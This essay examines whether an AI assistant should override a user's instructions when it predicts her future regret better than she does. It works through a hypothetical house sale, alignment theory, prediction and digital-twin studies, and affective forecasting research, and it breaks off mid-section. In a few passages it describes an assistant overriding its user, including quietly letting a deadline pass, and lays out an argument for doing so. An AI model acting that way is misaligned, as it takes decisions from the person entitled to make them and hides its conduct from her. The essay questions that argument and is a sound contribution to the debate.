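# When an AI assistant understands a person's wishes better than they can state them: whose judgment should govern?

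## What is the problem, and what exactly can come apart?

An AI assistant acts for someone. It reads that person's mail, books their flights, fills in their forms and, increasingly, spends money on their behalf. Economists call the person an agent acts for the "principal", and writers on AI have adopted the term. A principal's instructions are usually the best evidence of what the principal wants, so an assistant that follows them sensibly does well. The difficulty begins when the assistant's own predictions are better evidence. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages, purchases and changes of mind might forecast that person's reaction to a decision more accurately than the person can, and the forecast might contradict the instruction.

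Researchers have not settled what the assistant should do then. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, lists among its "underexplored" challenges the questions of when a system may resist a user's request for the sake of the user's longer-term good, and what should happen if its assessment of that good directly contradicts the user's own.

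### "What H wants"

Discussion usually starts from a definition by Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later settled on calling this "intent alignment" because others were using "alignment" more broadly.

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or miss a side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. If A buys apples for H, thinking H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned. A is aiming at "whatever H wants" under that description (philosophers call this the de dicto reading), even though apples are not what H wants. An assistant who knew everything about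 H would make fewer such mistakes, and Christiano would call that assistant better but not more aligned.

The fruit example is easy because H, on seeing the bag, would presumably agree that oranges were the thing to get. It is harder if H asks for apples and means apples, but A has excellent reason to think that H will enjoy oranges more and will wish, by evening, that A had bought them. Christiano's definition leaves open which fruit H wants in this case. "What H wants", he wrote, is "even more problematic" than "trying", and he made clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

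Three years later, on Daniel Filan's AI research podcast, AXRP, he conceded that "what Paul wants" can be interpreted in many ways and that it was unclear which one he meant. This did not trouble him much, because he was worried about AI working flagrantly against people, and on any sane reading of "wants", people do not want machines to kill them. That seems to me an adequate defence of the definition for its original purpose, but it does not help with the apple example.

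(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is a fair defence of the definition for its original purpose, but it gives no help with the apples.")

Christiano's own usage leans one way. According to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his who compiled a *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (IDA is a training scheme of Christiano's), he usually means a person's "actual" preferences: perhaps those they would reach after long thought with good AI helpers, and not the ones they would state if asked today. A reader's comment beneath the list draws the consequence. An AI built on that reading could reasonably tell its user not to take an action, because the user would prefer a different one after thinking longer. (Whether intent alignment then collapses into the learning of values is a dispute of its own.)

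### The job and the house

Suppose that Ruth, who is forty-six, lives alone in the family house she inherited from her parents. A company in Singapore has offered her a job. She tells her AI assistant to accept the offer and sell the house, and it has the authority to start both tonight. Based on ten years of her correspondence, it predicts with 90% confidence that she will regret the decision within a year. Suppose also that nine in ten of the forecasts it makes about Ruth at that confidence come true. Whether any machine could achieve this is an empirical question, but the example assumes that this one does. Selling the house would be harder to reverse than accepting the job, because Ruth can resign but probably can't buy the house back.

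Ruth's case differs from an ordinary misunderstanding. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have changed the instruction at once if shown the itinerary before the purchase, whereas Ruth says yes when asked whether she really means to sell the house.

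Her yes is her stated view. It normally travels with several other things, and in her case they may separate.

A person might choose differently if the assistant put the question differently. "Shall I sell the house?" and "Shall I sell it, or rent it out for a year?" may draw different answers. Economists have a cleaner example, the common ratio effect. When people are offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, many take the $30. When both probabilities are divided by four, giving a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, many of the same people switch. If U is the value a person puts on a prize, with nothing worth zero, the first choice implies U(30) > 0.8 × U(45). The second implies 0.25 × U(30) < 0.2 × U(45), which simplifies to U(30) < 0.8 × U(45), the reverse of the first. An assistant trying to learn this person's attitude to risk would get two conflicting answers, and expected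 utility theory gives it no way to choose between them.

Ellis and Huang used such choices in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose between 13 new pairs. A model that had only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, against 71% for a model that had only the written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, the gap nearly disappeared, so the preferences could be put into words, but participants had trouble doing so. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, participants did no better than chance at picking the one that represented them better. Three percentage points on small gambles is a modest difference, but it shows that people's stated views can differ from their choices even when they have every incentive to be clear.

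Another question is how Ruth will feel later. Regret involves comparing going with staying. She might be miserable in Singapore and still be glad she went, or she might regret going but would have regretted staying more. The assistant's 90% forecast covers only how she will feel if she goes, so to advise her to stay, it also needs to forecast how she would feel if she stayed.

Ruth's informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Even if she knew exactly how lonely the first winter would be, she might still want to go, because she has always meant to live abroad once and thinks that is worth a bad year. So a correct prediction that she will regret going doesn't settle what she would want with full information. Ruth a year from now isn't automatically a better judge either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,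 2024) separates preference changes due to learning from those due to drift, choice or adaptation to circumstances. The later preference is better informed if it came from learning. Otherwise it is only more recent, and it isn't obvious whether an assistant should serve the earlier or the later self.

The last is Ruth's interest, which is what is good for her whether or not she wants it. This can also differ from her informed preference, if she would knowingly trade her health for the adventure.

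### Six things an assistant could aim at

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked whether an AI agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person. He distinguished six possible targets for alignment, and his list is the standard one.

| Target | The agent does | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | Accepts and sells, at any price if she named none |
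| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Accepts and sells, on terms she would recognise as sensible |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour reveals I prefer | Perhaps keeps the house, if she has always come home early from long trips |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Depends on whether she would still go, knowing what the year will be like |
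| Interest or well-being | what is best for me, objectively speaking | Depends on how career, friends, health and independence weigh up |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | Depends on who has the moral standing to decide |

Ruth's stated view covers the first two rows. The predicted reaction, which is the assistant's forecast of how she will choose, feel or judge, is not in any row. It is evidence about a target, and we need an argument to show which one.

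Gabriel finds problems with every row. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as it did for King Midas, and intentions can be misinformed. Past behaviour fits many different sets of goals equally well, and there is little of it for choices people seldom face; Ruth has never emigrated. It may also reflect what she has learned to settle for. Informed preferences avoid many errors, but they can't be observed, so someone has to correct the preferences Ruth actually has, and even with full information she may want something harmful. Interest deals with self-harm better, and Gabriel thinks people agree more about the core of well-being than about rationality. But he lists autonomy among the goods that make up well-being, so an assistant that overrode Ruth for her own good would have to count the override itself as a harm to her.

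He ultimately favours the sixth target, principles anchored in values, partly because principles can combine a person's own direction with limits on it. His example is John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Mill's rule supports following Ruth's instruction, because she harms nobody. A principle that gave more weight to welfare might not. So under the sixth target, the question in a case like hers changes from what she wants to who has authority over it.

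### Why knowing more makes it harder

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants has a clear reason to ask and obey. In Christiano's example, an aligned assistant A decides whether to ask the person H about the apples by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano gives no formula, but if p is the chance that A's guess is right, L is the loss to H from a wrong guess, and c is the nuisance of being asked, then asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L > c. If L is 100 and c is 2, the expected loss is 30 when A is 70% sure, so A should ask. When A is 99% sure, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the nuisance of being asked, so the question isn't worth H's time.

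The same thing happens to obedience. While the assistant knows little about Ruth, her instruction is nearly all the evidence it has, so it can follow her without any theory of her rights. As it learns more about her, her instructions add less to what it can already predict. If it should still obey her at 90%, there must be another kind of reason, perhaps that the life is hers or that nobody outside the assistant can check its confidence.

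The problem also arises in more cases as assistants become more capable. Gabriel points out that very fast systems cannot wait for constant direction and will need to make sound decisions by default in situations their principals never foresaw. An assistant that handles those situations by predicting what its principal would want could also rely on such predictions when the principal has given an instruction.

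An assistant doesn't raise this problem just by knowing more than the person it helps. Christiano distinguishes an assistant that knows too little about the world, and so misses that an action has a side effect, from one that knows too little about the person's preferences, and so misses that the side effect is bad. Suppose Ruth's assistant knows, as an accountant would, that selling the house before April will double her tax bill. It tells her, she takes the fact into account, and she remains the authority on what she wants. If the assistant knows that she will miss the house, however, its judgment competes with hers on the one subject where people normally defer to her. In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. "Most people who move at your age come back within two years" is a fact about the world, but an assistant could base much of its forecast about Ruth on facts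 like it.

### Obey, override, or speak and then obey

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with preferences. Such an assistant respects a person's autonomy, and when the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, which in Ruth's case conflicts with respecting her autonomy.

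Developers cannot avoid leaning toward either a person's stated instructions or their past choices. Ellis and Huang found that when a participant's written instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. They link this difference to how the two models were trained.

Ruth's assistant could accept the job, put the house on the market and keep its forecast to itself, which is the plainest form of deference. It could override her, whether by openly declining to handle the sale (she can still ring an estate agent) or by quietly letting the deadline pass. Or it could tell her what it predicts and why, and then do as she says. If she hears the forecast and changes her mind, that ends the conflict. But she may listen, agree that the assistant is usually right about her, and still tell it to sell the house.

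## Can machines predict people better than people predict themselves?

In our example, we assumed that Ruth's assistant is right nine times in ten. Many people expect real machines to do as well. *Better than they know themselves?* (2023) discusses entrepreneurs, corporations and journalists who argue that algorithms understand people better than people understand themselves. In 2014, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know you better than your partner does, and perhaps better than you do.

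A machine that knows you better than your partner does may still not know you better than you know yourself, and different experiments test the two claims. Some compare a machine's guesses about someone with other people's guesses. Others compare how accurately a machine reproduces a person's answers to a questionnaire with how accurately the person reproduces them a few weeks later. A few studies compare an algorithm's forecast of what will happen to a person with that person's own forecast. Only these forecasting studies resemble Ruth's disagreement with her assistant, and they are the hardest to find.

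### Beating friends, family and strangers

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer model's judgments of personality with those of people's acquaintances. The 86,220 volunteers each completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model estimated their scores from the pages and other items they had liked on Facebook, while friends and relatives rated them on a ten-item questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own scores at r = 0.56, and Facebook friends' ratings at r = 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality* (2015), the model needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user then had about 227 likes.

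Accuracy was measured against the volunteers' own ratings, so no machine could have beaten the volunteers on that measure. The researchers compared the model with the volunteers only on outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's personality estimates predicted some of these better than the volunteers' self-rated scores did. But the volunteers were rating their personalities, not predicting these outcomes. A woman who rates herself as conscientious hasn't said how much she drinks, and she might answer quite accurately if someone asked her.

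*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared recommender systems with humans at guessing which jokes a person would find funny, a task that ought to favour humans. The systems beat strangers, friends and family. People were still reluctant to rely on the systems, partly because they thought it was easier to understand how a human makes recommendations.

Neither result involved a language model, and it should no longer surprise anyone that software with enough data can beat a friend at a narrow guessing task. A recent study comes closer to the kind of choice Ruth faces. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story ran to a few paragraphs and covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers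 randomly varied details such as income and age at death. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4, when it reasoned before choosing, agreed with a given person about 68% of the time, although it had no information about that person. A predictor can match people more often than another person does by naming the majority's choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer the same story. If exactly 80% did and everyone answered without error, a predictor that always named that story would match people 80% of the time, while a randomly chosen person would match them only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). They estimate that GPT-5.4 found the majority's choice in 92% of pairs when it reasoned first and in 86% when it answered directly. Its answers were also much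 steadier than people's.

The researchers then gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another run added answers to eight questions about matters such as work, money and risk. Neither meaningfully improved its predictions. GPT-5.4 predicted better than strangers did because it could identify what most Americans prefer. An assistant that relied on the same ability would tell Ruth what most people prefer, whether or not she shares those preferences.

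### Matching a person's own answers

Other researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals, often calling the simulations "digital twins". The most thorough attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. Participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received information about a participant, excluding the answers it had to predict, and answered in that participant's place. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

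| Basis of the prediction | Share of the person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model trained further on other participants' answers to the same test questions. Demographics added only about one point to the score from always giving the most popular answer. The interview and surveys together closed two thirds of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, and the fine-tuned model closed nearly four fifths.

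The model could look up some of the answers. The transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The results were different in economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with another player or put into a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed participants' choices by an average of 0.27 when they had only demographic data and 0.29 when they had interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives therefore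 did not help the model predict what they would do with real money. The simulated players stayed closer to the choice that maximises earnings than the human players did.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how these affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. If they are right, the gap matters a good deal for an assistant like Ruth's, because accepting a job and selling a house are choices with such stakes, and much of what she has written about such choices over ten years is talk rather than a record of what she did.

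### What retest consistency measures

Simple arithmetic shows that the 79.5% does not measure how well people know themselves, so a machine that reached 80% would not necessarily know them better than they know themselves.

Suppose a person has a settled preference between two options. She answers in line with it with probability 1 − q, and the rest of the time, because she is tired or careless, she picks at random. Asked on two occasions, she answers sincerely both times with probability (1 − q)², and then her answers agree. In every other case they agree half the time, by luck. Her retest consistency is therefore

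(1 − q)² + ½ × [1 − (1 − q)²].

In the life-story experiment, people who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same story 74% of the time. On this model, which Abdel Haq and colleagues use, q is about 0.30.

A machine that had access to her settled preference and always reported it would match her answer whenever she answered sincerely and half the time when she didn't, so it would score (1 − q) + q/2, or 85%. That is about eleven points higher than her own consistency. The machine would have no information about her preference that she lacks, and would score higher only because it leaves out the random noise in her answers.

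People can also be consistent when they know themselves poorly. Someone who says every January that she will go to the gym three times a week, and never goes, gives consistent answers but predicts her own behavior badly. Park and colleagues use the retest only to allow for measurement error, uncertainty and drift in the answers their simulations have to match, and it does that well. On many survey questions, such as how much confidence a person has in some institution, the person's own view is the only thing a machine could be right about.

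### This person or people in general

A simulation can also score high on accuracy while depending little on the individual. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built simulated twins of 500 people from a long-running German household panel and reached 78.8% accuracy at best. That figure is similar to the human retest result in the American study, but it comes from a more generous measure. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%, whereas Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey.

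An accuracy score in the seventies is little evidence by itself that a model can predict how one person differs from another. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe an earlier test, by Peng and colleagues, that used a dataset with more than 500 answers per person. Twins given the full record scored 74.8%, twins given 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. A better measure is whether the twins rank people correctly on each question, such as from least to most cautious or trusting. On that measure, the twins with the full record achieved a correlation of only about 0.2. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best result was 0.59, so this weakness can be reduced.

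Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with several open-weight models. Accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The simulated people also made more rational choices than real people do. In a vaccine scenario that tests whether people prefer the risks of doing nothing to the risks of acting, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the simulated people refused it, depending on the model.

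Park and colleagues did better on this point. Their simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics agreed more often with the generic simulation than with the person. So a strong model given detailed information about a person does capture something specific to that person.

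The kind of material may matter as much as the amount. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use people's Facebook posts to answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. Models given the posts did not consistently do better than models given no text, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the errors. The models often did badly with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and current ones might do better. But a personal assistant mostly has this kind of material. Ruth wrote her emails to arrange dinners and placate colleagues, not to explain herself as she might to an interviewer.

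Models can also struggle to predict moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two patients in need of one kidney. The study fine-tuned small open models on the first 30 choices from all 132 people combined, then tested them on the last ten. The best model improved from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. But when models were instead given a few of one person's choices as examples, they failed to recover that person's preferences.

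In another version of the task, participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. Before fine-tuning, language models almost never predicted a coin flip. Afterwards they did, but mostly when the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which a person had been undecided. For an assistant, this may be worse than an ordinary error, because if Ruth is torn about Singapore, a system that always picks an option will report a preference she doesn't have.

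### Beating a person's own forecast

People forecast their own behaviour badly. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarises research showing that they underestimate how long tasks will take, overestimate how generous they will be and expect to follow through on intentions that they later drop. They base their forecasts on their plans and neglect how similar plans turned out before. Observers who know something of a person's record tend to predict later completion dates and lower exam scores than the person does, and they are more accurate on exams and lab tasks. An algorithm trained on past behaviour would make the same correction.

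But outsiders can be too optimistic as well. *Crowds Believe in You* finds this in online prediction markets where outsiders bet on whether people will achieve their own goals.

Predictions about voting can be checked because American states record who turned out. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 pre-election interviews to those records. In all three elections they studied, past voting predicted turnout better than people's statements about whether they would vote. In 2008, more than half of those who said they would not vote did vote. Of the 70 who said this but had voted in both previous general elections, 76% voted.

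Wrong forecasts about voting don't seem to come from people forgetting their own record. In one of the surveys, callers asked a random half of the respondents whether they had voted in a recent election before asking about the next one. About 80% predicted correctly in either order.

People's stated forecasts may be wrong partly because they don't say what they actually expect. Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports a separate pair of studies in which campaign callers could tell which self-declared voters would stay at home. People the callers rated certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely, and the second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Some of these people, then, probably had a fair idea that they would not vote. A machine that predicts people's behavior more accurately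 than their stated forecasts may therefore not be more accurate than their private expectations.

Unemployment is a harder test, since finding a job also depends on employers. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) asked 1,158 newly unemployed Germans how likely they were to find work within six months. Nearly half said 100%. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on the employment records of people who had lost their jobs a year earlier. They also had the judgments of the job seekers' caseworkers.

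Almost 80% of the job seekers expected to find work, but only 53% did. Even so, their individual forecasts were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the algorithm and 59.7% for the caseworkers. These differences were not statistically significant. Combining the job seekers' forecasts with the algorithm's gave the best result, as it did for turnout.

| Contest | Person's own forecast | Records or algorithm | Both together |
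|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, United States, 2008 | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Turnout, New Jersey, 2009 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Turnout, Wisconsin, 2011 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| Finding work, Germany, 2012–13 | 63.0% | 64.7% | 66.2% |

The turnout rows give the share of variation that a statistical model explained, and the last row gives the share of correct predictions. The combined German rule predicted a job only if both the person and the algorithm did. The researchers had too few cases to test the rule on new data, so the 66.2% may slightly overstate its accuracy.

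These comparisons are old, and their algorithms are crude beside a current language model with access to someone's inbox, so a modern system might well outperform people by more. But the last column matters most for Ruth. Even job seekers who were wildly optimistic as a group had information that the records lacked. One may have heard privately that a former employer was about to hire. If an assistant dismissed Ruth's view because its own forecasts were usually better, it would lose such information and its forecasts would get worse.

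The assistant also can't just assume that she is too optimistic and discount her predictions. *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (University of Miami, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as if they might make mistakes later, though they almost never did. They also gave too little weight to payoffs they had not yet experienced. These two errors accounted for the behaviour of about 90% of participants. A person like that might turn down Singapore because she underrates how well she would cope there.

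An assistant's record with one person is also hard to interpret if the person hears its predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. Some adapted to the prediction, so the AI could become more accurate without getting better at predicting. If Ruth has heard her assistant's predictions for years, they may have caused some of its nine successes in ten.

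### From answers to wishes

Machines already do well at predicting what most people prefer, and behaviour that is repeated and recorded. They do worse with unusual people, genuine indecision and choices that require sacrifice. Emigrating at forty-six and selling the family house is very different from voting, and Ruth has no record of doing it. A forecast about her therefore has to rely heavily on data about other people, and the studies of life preferences and digital twins suggest that a model can score well this way while learning little about her.

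Even a perfect simulation of Ruth's answers would give an assistant no grounds for overriding her. If she says tonight that she wants to sell the house, the simulation will produce the same answer. To justify overriding her, the assistant would need to predict something other than her present answer, and success at matching answers is weak evidence that it can.

Her regret is at least something that one could check. A year from now, someone can ask Ruth whether she wishes she had stayed, though that reply will contain noise of its own and may depend on what sort of week she has had. None of the contests above tested a forecast of this kind against the person's own. (Psychologists have studied how well people predict their feelings, and their errors need separate treatment.)

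Her informed preference is harder, because nobody can observe it. Doctors face a related difficulty when they try to predict the wishes of patients who can no longer speak. Zhang and Ma's simulated twins were more rational than the people they stood for, but they also varied less. If the extra rationality came from insight into what each person would want on reflection, one would expect those wishes to still differ from person to person. A likelier explanation is that the model fills gaps in what it knows about someone with what a generic sensible person would want, which in Ruth's case might well be to keep the house.

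## Do people's errors about their future feelings justify overriding them?

When Ruth imagines her first year in Singapore, she is making what psychologists call an affective forecast, a prediction of how she will feel about a future event. People usually get the direction right. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) notes that they know a root beer will be more pleasant than a root canal. They are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, yet they choose jobs and spouses partly on such predictions. If Ruth is relying on a bad forecast and her assistant has a better one, stopping her might seem to help her get what she wanted.

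### How people misjudge their feelings

The best-known error is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect us. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected the assignment to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

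Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons for these errors. People picture the event and forget everything else that will be going on, such as deadlines and a car that needs fixing. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will explain away a setback. Job applicants rejected by one capricious interviewer felt better ten minutes later than those rejected by a whole panel, because one interviewer is easier to dismiss as unfair. People asked to predict their reactions did not anticipate the difference.

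A different error is to project a present state onto the future. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin modelled this in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let u(c, s) be the value of an outcome c to a person in state s. Someone who is in state s now, and will be in state t when the outcome arrives, ought to predict u(c, t). Instead she predicts

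(1 − α) × u(c, t) + α × u(c, s),

where α is 0 if she has no bias and 1 if she assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose leaving her present job is worth 80 to Ruth in tonight's mood, after a terrible week, and 40 in the calmer mood she will mostly be in next year. If α is 0.5, she predicts 60. An assistant with ten years of her mail might notice that she wants to resign every November, so this is an error it could plausibly catch.

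Regret is the feeling that matters most in her case. Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2004) studied it in *Looking forward to looking backward*. Students in a contest arranged household products by price in two orders and bet on one of them. They expected to feel more regret if the order they had rejected was correct than if both were wrong. But students who lost because they had rejected the correct order felt no more regret than those whose orders were both wrong. Subway riders made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train. According to Innovations Report's *Regrets, we’ve really had a few*, they had expected to blame themselves but blamed outside circumstances instead. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they don't need.

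The losers in that contest, however, received a small consolation prize, which may have softened the loss. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar contest without one and found the reverse. People who imagined a narrow loss marked their regret at an average of 104 mm on a 225 mm line, while people who suffered one marked it at 146 mm. In a card game straight afterwards, 78% of those who had suffered the narrow loss declined to risk their winnings on an extra card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined it.

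That result is less reliable than it looks. The analysis left out 12 of the 30 people who suffered the narrow loss because they did not believe some part of the set-up. Those 12 had reported an average of 95 mm. Including them would lower the group's average to about 125 mm and halve the gap.

Other studies also have mixed results. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), Sevdalis and Harvey found that people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation but slightly underpredicted it when their coursework marks were better than expected. In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making* (2016), Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues had 108 people keep diaries for eight days. The participants expected to regret 70% of the decisions they were about to make, and regretted 30% of those they had made. Worrying may have prevented some of the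 regret, since a person who expects to regret a decision can change it.

Ruth expects little regret, and her assistant expects a lot. If people do tend to expect too much regret, that would be a reason to doubt the assistant's forecast, especially if it learned about regret from what people write before they decide.

### Is the bias partly in the questions?

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected people were answering two different questions. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to mean "How will you feel about the loss?"

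They tested this with 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory in 2008. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations when the later question was about happiness in general, but the error was only 0.05 when it was about Obama's election. Obama's supporters had overestimated their general happiness by 0.48, but felt slightly happier about the election than they had predicted. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who received the general question said they had understood it to be about the election.

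Clarifying the question reduced the bias but did not remove it. Students who got a lower exam grade than expected had overestimated its effect on their general happiness by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. When two extra questions made the meaning of "in general" clear, the error fell to 0.63 points.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies.

| What researchers asked about actual feelings | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
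|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Only the first figure differed reliably from zero. The dormitory experiment is of that type, and its overestimate was about 1.0.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the meta-analysis had omitted many contrary studies, miscoded others, and averaged together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They argued that the claim of accuracy failed once these errors were corrected. The two sides never fully agreed, but later work has moved away from a single verdict. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) calls it "too simple" to conclude that people generally misjudge the intensity of their emotions, because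 studies have found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. In *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023), Carlson, Levine and colleagues studied decisions about careers, education, politics and health. People said they relied more on forecasts of how intensely they would feel than on forecasts of how often or how long, and they overestimated intensity the least.

The dispute affects what a forecast of regret means. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday emotions were no different from before. But when researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. If someone asks Ruth next year whether she regrets selling the house, the question will make her think about the house. She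 could sincerely say yes during a year she is mostly enjoying. The assistant's 90% forecast would then count as correct, although she would have learned little from it about what the year would be like.

### Asking a stranger

Because people imagine the future badly, Gilbert proposed that they instead ask someone who has already had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments that tested this, and National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes them in detail.

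In the first, female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some used the man's photograph and profile to predict how much they would enjoy the date. Others made the prediction knowing only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed before she went on her date. Predictions based on another woman's report were off by half as much as those based on the profile. Even so, 75% of the women thought the profile would have given the better forecast of the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would for the next one.

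In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and learned that someone would use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half learned only how one other student had felt on receiving the least flattering type. All the students then received that type. The predictions of those who had relied on the other student's reaction were 63% closer to their actual feelings. Another 63 students heard about the experiment and expected the descriptions to lead to more accurate predictions.

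Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette, in *Do you know what makes you happy?*, that people reject this kind of evidence because they "mistakenly believe that everyone is remarkably different from everyone else." An assistant with thousands of accounts by people who moved abroad in their forties could use the same method on a much larger scale. That is a better reason to trust its forecast than any claim to know Ruth intimately. If she dismisses the forecast because she thinks she isn't like other people, she may be making the same mistake as the speed daters.

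But a speed date lasts five minutes, and the women were reporting on the same man, whereas no stranger has lived Ruth's year in Singapore. The people who have written about moving there are those who went, and perhaps those who felt most strongly about it.

### The argument for overriding her

Someone who wants the assistant to act on all this needs to argue roughly as follows.

1. The assistant forecasts Ruth's later feelings better than she does.
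2. Ruth is making this choice in order to feel good later.
3. Her later feelings are the right measure of whether she chose well.
4. A person who is mistaken about her later feelings loses the right to make the choice.

Therefore, the assistant may turn down the job and keep the house. This conclusion depends on all four premises, and the psychological evidence directly supports only the first.

### Whether the assistant's forecast is better

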